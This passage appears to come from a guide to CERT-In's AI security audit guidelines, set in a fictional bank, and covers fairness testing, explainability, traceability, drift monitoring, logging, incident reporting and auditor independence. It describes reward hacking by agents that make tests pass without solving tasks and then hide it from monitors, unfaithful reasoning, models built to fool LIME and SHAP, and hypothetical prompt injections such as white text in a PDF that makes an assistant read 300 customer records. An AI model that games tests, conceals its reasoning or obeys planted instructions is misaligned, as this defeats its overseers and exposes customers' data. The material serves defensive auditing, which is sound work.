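Neither measure is obviously right for lending. Equal error rates fit the purpose of a loan better, but they depend on a fair judgement of who is qualified, which is much harder to get in practice than in the example. The bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its repayment data can't show whether the agent is wrongly refusing many good rural borrowers. The auditor can ask experienced loan officers to reassess a sample of refusals without seeing the agent's decision, though the officers may share the agent's biases. Lending to a small random sample of refused applicants would give better evidence, though it would cause some extra defaults.

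The auditor also needs enough applicants to distinguish a real gap from chance. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of 16 points is more than seven times the standard error, a measure of how much such a gap typically varies by chance. With 25 in each group, it is 1.2 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance. An auditor of a small lender may have to combine several years of applications, and should then check that the agent did not change during that period.

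A paired test avoids some of these difficulties. The auditor submits the same invented application twice, changing only the address from a city to a village, and repeats this with several hundred applications. If the agent approves 64 percent of the urban versions and 55 percent of the rural ones, the address is influencing its decisions. The bank then has to explain the difference, and it may have a sound reason, such as the resale value of a house offered as security. The test can miss indirect effects, because an agent that ignores addresses can still disadvantage villagers by requiring a long history of card payments, which fewer of them have.

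To do any of this, the auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. A bank has applicants' addresses but may have good reasons not to record their religion or caste. Without those records, the auditor can still run paired tests with names that suggest a particular community, but should report that nobody can calculate the actual approval rates by religion or caste.

Even a low-tier system needs some check of this kind. For the meeting summariser, the auditor could play recordings of people with different accents reading the same script. If the tool gets 3 percent of the words wrong for one speaker and 14 percent for another, some employees' contributions will be garbled in the minutes. The test takes an afternoon, which is about right for that system.

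### Explainability, and the trouble with explanations

A system is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular result. The auditor of the loan agent collects the reasons the bank gave refused applicants and checks whether they are true. Suppose the agent refuses a woman who earns 38,000 rupees a month, citing low income. The auditor resubmits her application with an income of 60,000 rupees and nothing else changed. If the agent still refuses her, low income was at best part of the explanation. If the auditor repeats this with 100 refusals and only 35 decisions change, the bank has been giving many customers reasons they can't act on.

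The test is simple because it checks what the agent does, not what it writes about itself. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) supports that approach with a study of language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so honest reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

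The experiment used exam questions and two models from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about a loan agent built on a current model. But they are low enough that an auditor shouldn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof of how it reached a decision. If the agent took the applicant's village into account, its explanation may mention only her income. The written reasoning is still worth reading, because if the village does appear there, the auditor can test whether it affected the decision.

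Other explanation methods work from outside the model. The widely used LIME and SHAP make many small changes to an application, observe how the model's output changes, and estimate how much each fact contributed. A dishonest developer can defeat these methods because the altered applications often look unlike real ones, and a model can learn to recognise them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a classifier that based its decisions on race for real records and on harmless facts for artificial ones. The explanations then pointed to the harmless facts. An auditor can make this deception harder by testing with realistic applications and comparing the results with decisions the agent has already made for real customers.

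For a decision as important as a loan, the bank could avoid much of the problem by using a simpler model. If a credit score is a weighted sum of ten facts, anyone with the formula can calculate exactly how many points each fact added or removed. The bank could still use a language model to extract the ten facts from the applicant's documents, and a clerk could check them against the originals. The simpler formula may predict defaults slightly less accurately, and the auditor should ask whether the bank has measured the difference.

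### Human oversight and incident response

CERT-In treats both as part of effective assurance, whether or not either is a domain. To test human oversight, the auditor can mix invented applications with obvious errors into the queue of an employee who reviews the loan agent's decisions, with payments switched off for those cases. If the employee catches only four of ten, the bank can't rely on that review to stop fraud. The employee's manager should know the date of the test, but the employee should not.

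To test incident response, the auditor can stage a successful prompt injection and ask the bank to prepare the report it would send to CERT-In. The staff have six hours to establish what the assistant disclosed and to whom. A team that has practised only for stolen passwords may spend the first two hours arguing about whether a chatbot's disclosure counts as a security incident.

The 2025 audit guidelines already provided for separate audits of some related subjects. Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean* lists audits of log management, vendor risk and digital forensic readiness alongside AI system audits. A bank that has recently commissioned one of the related audits could give the results to its AI auditor, who would then need to check only whether that audit covered the AI systems.

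### Traceability: following one answer back

The most specific audit requirement in the published accounts is that companies must be able to trace their training data, prompts, configurations and system changes at every stage of an AI system's life, and that others must be able to verify these independently, Business Standard reports. Traceability goes further than an inventory such as an AIBOM, which lists a system's components, because it requires the organisation to connect a particular result to the components and settings that produced it.

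Suppose a customer complains that the bank's assistant told her she could withdraw a fixed deposit early without a penalty. The bank charges 1 percent. The auditor starts with her conversation and works backwards:

| Record | What it shows | How the auditor can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The text she received on Tuesday at 14:32 | Compare it with the customer's own copy |
| Model version | The version that produced the answer, released three weeks earlier | Ask the supplier for its release records |
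| Configuration | The randomness setting, and permission to search the bank's documents | Compare the file's hash value with the approved one |
| Prompt | The bank's standing instructions (version 41), her question, and a passage from a document on deposits | Rebuild the full prompt from the stored parts |
| Source document | Deposit terms from 2024, which the bank had since replaced | Ask the department that sets the terms |
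| System change | An administrator restored the document folder from an old backup on Monday night | Compare the change record with the backup server's log |

The auditor now suspects the old document and tests this by rerunning the same prompt with the same model version and configuration. The assistant gives the wrong answer in 19 of 20 attempts. When the auditor replaces the 2024 terms with the current ones, the assistant gives the right answer in all 20. The restored folder caused the error, and everyone who asked about deposits after Monday night may have received the same wrong answer. The bank can find those customers by searching for prompts that contained the old document.

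If the bank had stored only the questions and answers, its staff would probably have blamed the model for making things up. They might have spent weeks rewriting the standing instructions without removing the old terms from the folder.

The trail is weaker for the training data. The supplier may be able to name the datasets it used for a model version, but it usually can't show which of the billions of sentences in them led to a particular answer. CERT-In's requirement can reasonably be read as asking for the origin and version of each dataset and a record of how the developer changed it. If the bank trained the model itself, an auditor could check these details by asking the bank to rebuild the training dataset from its original sources and comparing the two hash values. If they don't match, something changed without a record. A bank that uses a supplier's model can't run this check and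 has to obtain the supplier's evidence through its contract.

Independent verification requires more than a record, because an administrator who can restore a folder may also be able to delete the log entry about it. The bank can guard against this by sending a copy of each entry to a system that the administrator can't alter. It can also include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an entry breaks the match with all those after it. The auditor tests these safeguards by altering an entry in a copy of the log and seeing whether the bank's checks detect the change.

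The word "prompts" could mean only the standing instructions that the bank writes, or it could also include every message that customers type. The broader reading serves the purpose better, because the bank can't trace the answer about the deposit without the customer's question. But customers type account numbers and family troubles into chatbots, so a complete store of their messages would be a tempting target for attackers. The bank can reduce the risk by encrypting the messages and requiring two people to approve each search. Its auditor should treat the store of prompts as another sensitive system within the audit's scope.

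### Do fairness and explainability belong in a security audit?

A critic could reasonably object that CERT-In has combined two different jobs. Security means stopping people from misusing a system or its data, but the loan agent can treat villagers unfairly without any attacker being involved. Experts at breaking into networks may know little about statistics or lending. An audit also has a limited budget, so checking approval rates leaves less time for testing hostile prompts. And because the measures of fairness conflict, as the two loan agents show, a finding of bias depends on a choice of values, unlike a finding about a stolen password.

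CERT-In says the scope is wider because neither ethical principles nor conventional cyber security controls are enough on their own to govern AI. That is a good reason to test models as well as servers, and to ask who is responsible for them. But a critic could accept this and still want a different specialist to examine fairness.

The case for including explainability in a security audit is stronger, because it helps investigators find attacks. If the fraud detector approves a large transfer and its explanation shows that it relied mostly on an odd reference text, the bank has a clue that someone poisoned its training data. Without an explanation, the transfer looks like any other mistake. Research showing that explanations can be unreliable weakens this argument somewhat, but an unreliable explanation is still better than none if the auditor tests it.

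Fairness checks can occasionally reveal an attack too. A sudden rise in wrongful refusals for one district might mean that someone has tampered with that district's records. But most unfair treatment has ordinary causes, such as old data or a badly chosen rule, so the security argument for including this domain is weak. The practical argument is stronger because the auditor already has access to the model, the data and the decision records. A second team would have to obtain all of it again, which would cost the bank more and create another copy of its customers' data.

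The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Framework* from the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits India's government, also has a chapter on auditing AI. A ministry might therefore have two sets of auditors asking about the same benefits system, and would do well to keep one set of evidence for both.

A single audit with separate conclusions on security and fairness would probably work best. A security specialist would test the loan agent against attackers and rate the flaws by severity. Someone who understands lending and statistics would examine the agent's decisions and report which fairness measure they chose, why they chose it and the figures, without converting them into a severity score. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* advises auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures as the technology and the rules change.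 The auditor's judgement affects the result more on fairness than in any other domain, so the bank's board should be able to see where the auditor used it.

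## Continuous monitoring, logs and reassessment

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. CERT-In says effective assurance also requires continuous monitoring in the months until the next audit. Business Standard reports that the amount of monitoring depends on the system's risk tier.

The guidelines reportedly set only two time requirements between audits: organisations must keep logs for 180 days and report security incidents within six hours. The reports mention no monitoring interval and no list of events that call for a reassessment, so organisations have to set their own schedules. The schedules suggested below for the fictional bank are not CERT-In's.

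According to Narayanan and colleagues, the insurance regulator's 2023 guidelines already require insurers and insurance intermediaries to monitor their systems continuously and synchronise their clocks. They must also keep security and application logs for long periods and report cyber incidents quickly to both the regulator and CERT-In. An insurer with a claims chatbot therefore has a reason to monitor it even if the AI audit guidelines are not legally binding.

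### Why a system can fail after passing an audit

A system can pass an audit and then fail even if nothing about it changes. Suppose the bank's assistant reveals another customer's details in one conversation out of 10,000. An auditor who tries 500 conversations has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failure (0.9999 to the power of 500). If the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day, it will reveal customers' details about five times daily. The bank can discover failures this rare only by monitoring real conversations.

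Something usually changes. The supplier may replace the model, or a document that staff add to the folder the assistant searches may contain a malicious instruction. Customers may start asking for tax advice, which nobody tested. Attackers also invent new kinds of hostile prompts, so the assistant can become easier to break even if its software stays the same.

### Measuring drift

A model can also become less reliable because the people or payments it assesses have changed, which statisticians call drift. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index (PSI). It compares the data a model receives now with a baseline, such as the data from the time of the audit. An analyst divides the data into bands and calculates this for each band:

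(current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the PSI is the sum over all bands. The two factors are both positive if a band has grown and both negative if it has shrunk. Their product is therefore positive in both cases, so growth in one band can't cancel out shrinkage in another.

With invented figures for the loan agent, the calculation looks like this:

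| Applicant's monthly income (rupees) | Share at the audit | Share six months later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25,000 | 20% | 39% | 0.127 |
| 25,000 to 49,999 | 30% | 31% | 0.000 |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 100,000 or more | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.237** |

Credit scorers commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as large change. Some lenders act at 0.2. None of these thresholds comes from CERT-In. A bank that acts at 0.2 would investigate this result, while one that waits for 0.25 might not, even though the share of applicants in the lowest band has almost doubled. The individual bands are therefore worth checking as well as the total.

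The index shows the applicants have changed, but not that the agent's decisions have become worse. Perhaps the bank opened branches in poorer districts and the agent assesses the new applicants well. The agent's decisions can also get worse while the PSI stays near zero. If a large local employer is about to close, applicants may report the same incomes as before, but many more of them will default. The bank would see this only in repayments, where missed first instalments are the earliest sign.

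Small samples cause false alarms. Measured against a large baseline, 30 applicants in four bands will give an average PSI of about 0.1 even if nothing has changed. With 3,000 applicants, the average is about 0.001. A small lender should therefore calculate the index quarterly instead of weekly.

### What to watch, and who steps in

Income bands suit the loan agent, but the bank's other systems need different measures. A reasonable plan for the three invented systems might be:

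| | Meeting summariser (low tier) | Customer chatbot (high tier) | Loan agent (critical tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank watches | Model version and list of users | Topics, refusals, and customer records read per conversation | Approval rates, drift, payments, and changes to applicants' records |
| How often | Monthly | Automatic alarms at all hours; staff read a sample daily | Automatic alarms and payment limits at all hours; staff review decisions daily |
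| Who can step in | Anyone who attended the meeting can correct the text | An on-call analyst can cut off access to accounts | An on-call manager can stop the agent and hold payments |

Human oversight of a running system means that someone can see what it is doing and can stop it, or reverse a decision, before harm is done. The summariser's ordinary readers are enough to oversee it. Reading all of the chatbot's 50,000 daily conversations, at one minute each, would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts, so software has to choose which ones people read. The bank should add a random sample, because the software will miss problems that its designers did not foresee.

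Keeping one person on duty at all times is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so it takes more than four employees working 40 hours each, even without allowing for holidays. That would be over a third of the staff at the twelve-person startup that sells a loan agent. Hindustan Times reports no relaxed standards for small firms with high-risk or critical systems. The startup could share an on-call service with other firms, but the people on call would need the authority and permissions to stop the agent.

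With automatic limits, less depends on a quick human response. Once the loan agent has paid out one million rupees in a weekend, the bank's payment system could hold further payments until a manager approves them. The fifty false applications described earlier would then cost the bank at most one million rupees instead of ten million. The limit belongs in the payment system because an attacker who has manipulated the agent may also be able to make it ignore a limit in its own instructions.

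### When to reassess a system

According to Mondaq, the 2025 audit guidelines already call for fresh scrutiny after significant changes. Narayanan and colleagues write that operators of critical information infrastructure must analyse vulnerabilities, threats and risks whenever they make significant upgrades. Outside India, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) also expects an independent assessment after significant changes. For AI systems, the difficulty is deciding which changes are significant.

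Every new model version should be tested, but a full audit isn't always worth the cost. If the supplier updates the model every month and an audit costs two million rupees, auditing every version would cost 24 million rupees a year. The bank could instead run its 500 hostile prompts on each new version and call in the auditor if the results get clearly worse. If the old version failed on 5 prompts and the new one fails on 8, the difference could easily be due to chance. A rise from 5 to 15 is more than twice its standard error, so the bank should keep the old version in service while it investigates.

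This works only if the bank knows that the model has changed. To detect unannounced updates, the bank can ask the model the same 50 questions every morning and compare the answers with earlier ones. Some variation is normal because the model's output is partly random, but if half the answers change in style or length overnight, the bank should ask the supplier what happened.

New data requires a narrower check. When the bank retrains its fraud detector, it should repeat the tests for wrong labels and poisoned examples, then compare the new detector with the old one on the same payments. When staff add documents to the assistant's folder, they can scan the new files for hidden text and ask the assistant a few questions whose answers depend on them.

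New tool access usually matters more than a new model, because it changes the worst plausible incident. If the bank lets its meeting summariser email minutes to people outside the bank, an instruction spoken or pasted into a meeting could make it send confidential plans to a competitor. The system would then no longer belong in the low tier, even though its model is the same. The bank should reclassify the system and complete any extra tests before switching on email.

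An incident also calls for a reassessment, which should go beyond the flaw the attacker used. If a malicious invoice made the invoice assistant forward documents, the bank should check every other system that reads files from outsiders. It should also ask why the last audit missed the flaw. If the auditor left the assistant's email permission out of scope, the bank needs to change the permission and include it in the scope of future audits.

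### Logs across all AI components

Enterprises conducting AI security audits must keep logs for 180 days and synchronise time "across all AI components", Business Standard reports. The purpose is forensic readiness, which means having usable evidence before an investigation starts. Both rules build on the 2022 Directions, which don't list the parts of an AI system whose clocks must agree.

For the bank's assistant, those parts would include the model, the document search, the customer database and the prompt gateway, which receives customers' messages and passes them to the model. If a supplier hosts the model, the bank needs a contract that gives it the model's logs and requires the supplier to keep its clock accurate. Without both, the bank lacks a reliable record of the step that determined the assistant's action.

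Suppose a customer uploads a PDF as proof of address, and the file contains an instruction in white text for the assistant to look up every customer in Pune. The assistant's database account can read all customer records, so the search works. The gateway logs the time of each reply but not its text.

| Log | Entry | All clocks correct | Database clock three minutes slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Customer uploads a PDF | 02:14:05 | 02:14:05 |
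| Model | Assistant requests a customer search | 02:14:09 | 02:14:09 |
| Database | Assistant's account reads 300 records | 02:14:10 | 02:11:10 |
| Gateway | Assistant sends a reply | 02:14:17 | 02:14:17 |

If the clocks are correct, the investigator can trace the attack from the file to the search, the records and the reply, which all occurred within 12 seconds. They can then open the PDF and find the white text.

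Because the database clock is slow, someone seems to have read the records almost three minutes before the customer uploaded anything. The assistant's request at 02:14:09 appears to have had no result. The investigator could reasonably conclude that a thief logged in directly with the password to the assistant's database account. The bank would then change the password but leave the assistant as it was, and the same PDF would work again the next night.

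A careful investigator might notice that other database entries are also three minutes early and correct for it. That is harder if the clock's error varies or if someone has since reset the clock. The bank can also give each customer message a unique number and have every component record it, so that the investigator can match the entries even if a clock is wrong. But an intruder who connects directly to the database leaves no such number, so the bank still needs accurate clocks.

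### An intrusion discovered on day 200

In a hypothetical attack on a bank, an intruder steals an employee's password on day 1 and plants a malicious document in the assistant's folder on day 3. The intruder uses the document to copy customer records on day 12, then returns to copy more on days 90 and 150. The bank discovers the intrusion on day 200. If it keeps exactly 180 days of logs, its oldest entries are from day 21.

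The bank can still see the two later thefts, but not how the intruder got in or whose records were stolen on day 12. It may delete the malicious document but miss the stolen password. It can't tell which customers to warn about the first theft, so it has to warn everyone whose records the assistant could read. Backups of the folder may show when the document appeared, but not who put it there.

The loss continues during the investigation unless someone stops the automatic deletion. If the bank takes ten days to do that, it also loses the logs from days 21 to 30. Suspending deletion should therefore be among the first steps in any response.

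Privacy is a better reason than storage costs to delete text after 180 days. If each of the 50,000 daily conversations takes up 10 kilobytes, 180 days of text comes to 90 gigabytes, and a full year to only about 183. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025 also call for certain logs to be kept for one year, to help organisations investigate unauthorised access.

### The privacy cost of stored prompts

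People may obtain a store of customers' messages lawfully as well as by theft. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. In India, CERT-In can demand logs after an incident.

The bank could avoid the problem by recording only who wrote each message, when they sent it, which model version answered and which tools it used. With those records, an investigator could work out the order of events in the Pune case, but would not find the white text that caused them. The bank would also not meet CERT-In's requirement that prompts be traceable, at least if the requirement covers customers' messages.

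Masking partly protects customers whose messages are logged. Before the gateway stores a message, it can replace account and phone numbers with codes and store the key separately. This makes a stolen log less useful for fraud. But it doesn't hide what a customer wrote about her husband's gambling, which may identify her to anyone who knows the family.

A sensible compromise is to keep the full text, masked and encrypted, for 180 days and then delete it automatically, unless investigators need it. The bank could keep the times, model versions, tool use and number of records read for a year or more. In the day-200 case, it would still know when the first theft happened and how many records the intruder copied. The bank should also tell customers that it stores their messages, and for how long.

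### How well monitors catch misbehaving agents

People can't read every log to find problems, so companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. Research from 2025 suggests that this catches much misbehaviour but is far from reliable.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied an AI agent that cheated on programming tasks, such as by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions caught 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the agent during training for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A bank should therefore log an agent's reasoning if it can, though some suppliers provide only a summary. It should not treat reasoning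 that shows no misconduct as proof of good behaviour.

In *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents received an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and other models tried to identify the harmful runs. Given one harmful and one innocent run, the best monitor would rate the harmful one as more suspicious 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that human reviewers helped most when they looked only at runs a monitor had already flagged.

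These were laboratory tests with 2025 models, and both agents and monitors have changed since. In the October 2026 cases, AI providers found intrusions by their own agents that the affected Indian organisations had missed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026). The providers had an advantage because they could compare the tasks they had given their agents with what the agents did. An organisation that runs its own agents has records of both and can make the same comparison.

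Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Say the bank's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and misbehave in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones will raise about 108 alarms, of which 8 are real. At 15 minutes each, checking them all takes 27 hours of work a day. The bank can reduce this by first checking alarms that involve money or customer data, but more than nine in ten will still be false. Staff may start to dismiss alarms without looking, so managers should occasionally stage an attack and see whether anyone responds.

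### From the alarm to the six-hour report

If monitoring works well, the PDF attack might set off an alarm because the assistant has read 300 customer records in one conversation, when it normally reads no more than three.

| Time | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| 02:20 | The alarm alerts the on-call analyst |
| 02:35 | The analyst suspends log deletion and saves copies of the logs |
| 02:50 | The analyst confirms that nobody had planned a test, and cuts off the assistant's access to customer records |
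| 03:45 | The logs lead to the PDF and its white text |
| 04:30 | The analyst lists the 300 affected customers and searches for other uploads of the same file |
| 05:15 | The head of security decides that the bank must report the attack |
| 06:00 | The bank sends CERT-In a first report |
| 08:20 | Six hours have passed since the alarm |

Before the decision to report, the analyst triages the alarm by finding out whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do first. The analyst cuts off the assistant's access before finding the cause, because each further conversation could expose more customers. The first report can state what the bank knows at 06:00 and list what it is still investigating, such as whether the customer who uploaded the file used a false identity.

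If nobody is on call, an analyst might not read the alarm until 09:00. The six hours run from when the bank notices the incident, and CERT-In could argue that this means the time of the alarm, because the bank installed it in order to notice such incidents. That argument seems stronger than the bank's possible reply that a person has to notice the incident, since a bank could then delay its deadlines by leaving alarms unread. A cautious bank counts from the alarm, so it needs someone on call at night for a high-risk system.

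### Deciding whether an odd answer is an incident

There is little doubt that the alarm over 300 records indicates a security incident. Many odd outputs are harder to judge, because an attack, a software fault or chance can make a model produce the same strange answer. Business Standard's account refers to "all AI-related security incidents", which leaves the bank to decide what counts as one.

The bank should first establish the effect, which it can often do within six hours, while finding the cause may take weeks. If the assistant tells a customer someone else's balance, the customer has seen data without authorisation, whether or not anyone attacked the system. CERT-In's 2022 definition of an incident also covers suspected events, so the bank doesn't need proof of an attack before reporting. If the assistant answers a question about deposits with a poem, nobody has gained access to anything,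 and the bank can record the answer without reporting it.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a customer persuades the assistant to reveal its standing instructions. If they contain only advice on tone, the customer has got around a restriction but the harm is slight, and the bank could defend a decision not to report the incident. If they contain the name of an internal database and the rules for approving refunds, the bank has good reason to report it, because the customer has obtained confidential information that could help in a later attack.

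Repeated errors can also indicate an incident. One wrong interest rate is probably an ordinary error, but if forty customers get the same wrong rate after someone changed a document, the bank should suspect tampering. Staff will see the connection only if they record each error in one place, including those they decided not to report.

Reporting every suspicion could overload CERT-In with trivial cases, when it already handles millions of incidents a year. CERT-In could reduce this risk by publishing examples of AI outputs that do and do not need a report. Until it does, the bank could report any suspected incident for which it can't rule out unauthorised access, tampering or disruption by the fifth hour. If a report turns out to be mistaken, the bank only has to send CERT-In a follow-up message. But if it fails to report an incident that the 2022 Directions cover, it risks prosecution, and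 other organisations with the same assistant lose the chance of an early warning.

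## Who may conduct an AI security audit

The bank's own staff can monitor its assistant, but they may not be independent enough to audit it. Higher risk tiers call for more independent audits, but published accounts such as Business Standard's don't specify who may audit at each tier. They mention third-party assurance without saying whether the third party must be an empanelled auditor, and they report no separate AI category on CERT-In's list of approved auditors. A company with a critical system therefore can't tell whether it may use an outside firm that isn't on the list.

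CERT-In has tested each empanelled firm, receives its audit reports and can remove it from the list for poor work. An unlisted firm can be just as independent of the bank, but it is not subject to these checks.

Until CERT-In clarifies the point, a bank could divide the work like this (the division is a suggestion, not CERT-In's):

| Tier | Who could audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Qualified staff who neither built the system nor run it | Meeting summariser |
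| Moderate | The internal audit department, with an outside firm every second or third year | Chatbot that can see only the logged-in customer's account |
| High | An outside firm every year, preferably empanelled | Chatbot that can read the whole customer database |
| Critical | An empanelled firm with AI specialists, more than once a year | Loan agent |

CERT-In called for internal audits in 2025, which supports having the bank's own staff do part of this work. However, CERT-In doesn't present internal audits as a substitute for the yearly comprehensive audit.

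### How an AI audit fits the existing system

If the bank hires an empanelled firm, the 2025 audit guidelines apply because they cover AI system audits. The firm must send its report to CERT-In under the five-day rule, as with any other audit. The lead auditor and the head of the firm both sign the certificate. The reporting duty applies to empanelled auditors, so CERT-In would not automatically receive an audit by the bank's own staff or an unlisted firm.

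This gives a company with a badly designed chatbot a reason to avoid empanelled auditors. If its own tester finds a working prompt injection that nobody has yet exploited, the company can choose whether to report it, whereas CERT-In will eventually read about the same flaw if an empanelled auditor finds it. CERT-In may learn of the flaw much sooner, because AZB & Partners interprets the 2025 rules as requiring auditors to report high-risk vulnerabilities, as well as breaches, immediately. Requiring empanelled auditors for the top two tiers would remove this incentive where it matters most.

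The AI audit guidelines can also affect the bank's ordinary yearly audit. In 2025 CERT-In told auditors to include in the scope of every audit, by default, the guidelines and directions it issues "from time to time". On a plain reading, that now includes the AI audit guidelines. An auditor examining the bank's network would therefore have good reason to ask whether the bank has assigned risk tiers to its AI systems and audited them in the nine domains.

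If the bank has done neither, the auditor can record the gap, though doing so doesn't make the guidance legally binding. The bank's board and CERT-In would both see the finding, so a company that has never commissioned an AI audit might have to explain why in its next ordinary audit.

### What the auditor needs to know

Published accounts of the AI audit guidelines mention no particular qualification for auditors. Under the general requirements of 2025, auditors must work competently, question assumptions, look for supporting evidence and keep up with new threats. A firm that has tested networks for fifteen years could meet all of these in its usual work and still not know how to look for poisoned training data.

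The bank therefore has to check for AI skills itself. It can start with the skills listed in each firm's snapshot. Mondaq notes that auditees must check every assigned auditor against the snapshot and refuse last-minute replacements. This matters especially for AI audits, because a firm may win the contract thanks to one specialist and then send someone else. The bank could also give the proposed auditors a small test assistant with three planted flaws and see what they find in an afternoon.

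Contracts written for conventional audits may not require these skills. The government order that AAATECH disclosed requires an empanelled agency with expertise in comprehensive audits of applications and their infrastructure. A firm could meet that requirement without having tested a language model. A department that wants its benefits system audited should also specify in the contract the AI work it expects, such as adaptive prompt-injection tests or a comparison of error rates between groups.

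CERT-In bars freelancers, so a firm can't fill a gap in its skills by bringing in a machine-learning researcher for two weeks. Someone outside the audit team must also review the report. If the firm's only AI specialist does the testing, the reviewer can check whether the report is clear and complete but may not notice that the tests were too easy. A firm therefore needs at least two people who understand AI systems.

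The bank has more freedom than the firm because it may seek outside expert help. It could hire a university statistician to examine the loan agent's decisions and give the results to the auditor as evidence. The auditor would still need to repeat some of the calculations because the statistician works for the bank.

### The CSPAI certificate

In September 2024 CERT-In and the cyber security company SISA launched a qualification in AI security, the Certified Security Professional in Artificial Intelligence (CSPAI). The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, described it to the lower house of Parliament in July 2026. According to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), the programme teaches cyber security professionals to secure AI systems, handle AI-related threats and deploy AI in business in a trustworthy way. The American accreditation body ANAB has approved the programme.

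ANI's account of the minister's reply doesn't include the number of people who hold the certificate. Published accounts of the AI audit guidelines don't suggest that auditors need one. For a client, the certificate is useful evidence that someone has studied the subject, but it can't show how well that person will test a particular chatbot. An auditor who lacks the certificate but has broken into several AI agents with their owners' permission may be the better choice.

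CERT-In could get stronger evidence by adding an AI system to its entrance tests. It already gives applicants virtual machines with known flaws and could also give them a chatbot with excessive database permissions, a malicious document in its search folder and a few poisoned training examples. CERT-In could still mark answers about these fixed flaws against a master list. Prompt injection would be harder to mark because an attack that works for one applicant may fail for the next by chance. For that test, CERT-In could give every applicant the same number of hours and count how many of ten protected records each one extracts.

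### A firm that audits its own work

Suppose in March the bank pays a security consultancy six million rupees to set up its customer chatbot. The consultancy writes the chatbot's standing instructions and gives it one password to the whole customer database. In October the bank needs an audit. The consultancy is also an empanelled auditor, already knows the system, and offers to do it for one million rupees.

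The offer is attractive because another firm would need perhaps two weeks to learn what the consultancy already knows. But the most important finding in an honest audit would be that the database password gives the chatbot far too much access. The consultancy would have to rate a flaw in its own design as high or critical, and the bank might then ask for some of its six million rupees back.

Even honest auditors would be at a disadvantage when testing their own work. The engineer who chose the single password presumably believed the standing instructions would stop the chatbot from showing one customer another's records. If that engineer also designs the tests, they will probably try the attacks they had in mind when they wrote the instructions. An outsider is more likely to try something the engineer never considered.

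Sending a different team from the same consultancy doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because CERT-In's 2025 definition covers cases in which "the same entity" implements security controls and then audits them. A different team would help with the blind spots, but both teams would still share the company's financial interest.

The definition requires the parties to disclose and manage such conflicts. Telling the bank gives the consultancy only weak grounds to continue, because CERT-In also writes that such overlaps undermine the audit's independence, and disclosure doesn't restore it. The safest option is to have another firm audit the whole chatbot. The consultancy can hand over its design notes and answer questions, which saves the new auditor some of the two weeks. The consultancy could still audit an unrelated system, such as the network in the bank's branches, if the bank is satisfied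 that the larger contract won't influence it.

Splitting the chatbot's audit between two firms would be worse. If the consultancy audited the model and the other firm audited the database, both might fail to test what happens when a manipulated model uses its database password.

The same problem can arise after the audit. Suppose the new firm finds the password flaw and offers to fix it for a further fee. CERT-In expects the auditing firm to carry out the follow-up too, so the firm would be checking its own repair. The new firm should recommend that the database release only the logged-in customer's records, and leave the bank or another contractor to make the change.

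Less obvious conflicts of interest need the same attention. An auditor that sells a prompt-injection filter has a reason to find that the bank needs one, and an auditor that resells the model has a reason to find few faults in it. Past work is harder to judge because the definition sets no time limit. The consultancy should not audit its own instructions and permissions if they are still in use after three years, but the old contract matters much less if the bank has replaced everything.

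The contract should also protect the client if the auditor turns out to be unsuitable. According to Mondaq, the 2025 rules require multi-year contracts to let the client stop the audit and choose another firm if the auditor's credibility becomes doubtful. AZB & Partners adds that the client may make the auditor and its staff liable by contract. These terms are most useful if the bank learns only after the work has begun that the auditor has a conflict of interest, such as a stake in the model supplier.

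### Whether there are enough auditors

The most recent count in the published accounts is PIB's figure of 231 empanelled organisations in January 2026. These firms vary widely in size, and CERT-In doesn't require any of them to know about AI. There appears to be no public count of auditors with AI skills. Reading all 231 snapshots could give an estimate, but firms describe their own skills in them, and a firm may list "AI security" on the basis of a two-day course.

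A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose an AI audit takes one specialist 20 working days, leaving aside the reviewer's time. A specialist with 220 working days a year can then do 11 audits. For demand, take only the 345 organisations that joined CERT-In's exercises in June and July 2026, and suppose each has ten AI systems that need an outside audit every year:

| AI specialists per empanelled firm | Audits the firms can do in a year | Audits needed | Difference |
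|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,541 | 3,450 | 909 too few |
| Two | 5,082 | 3,450 | 1,632 to spare |

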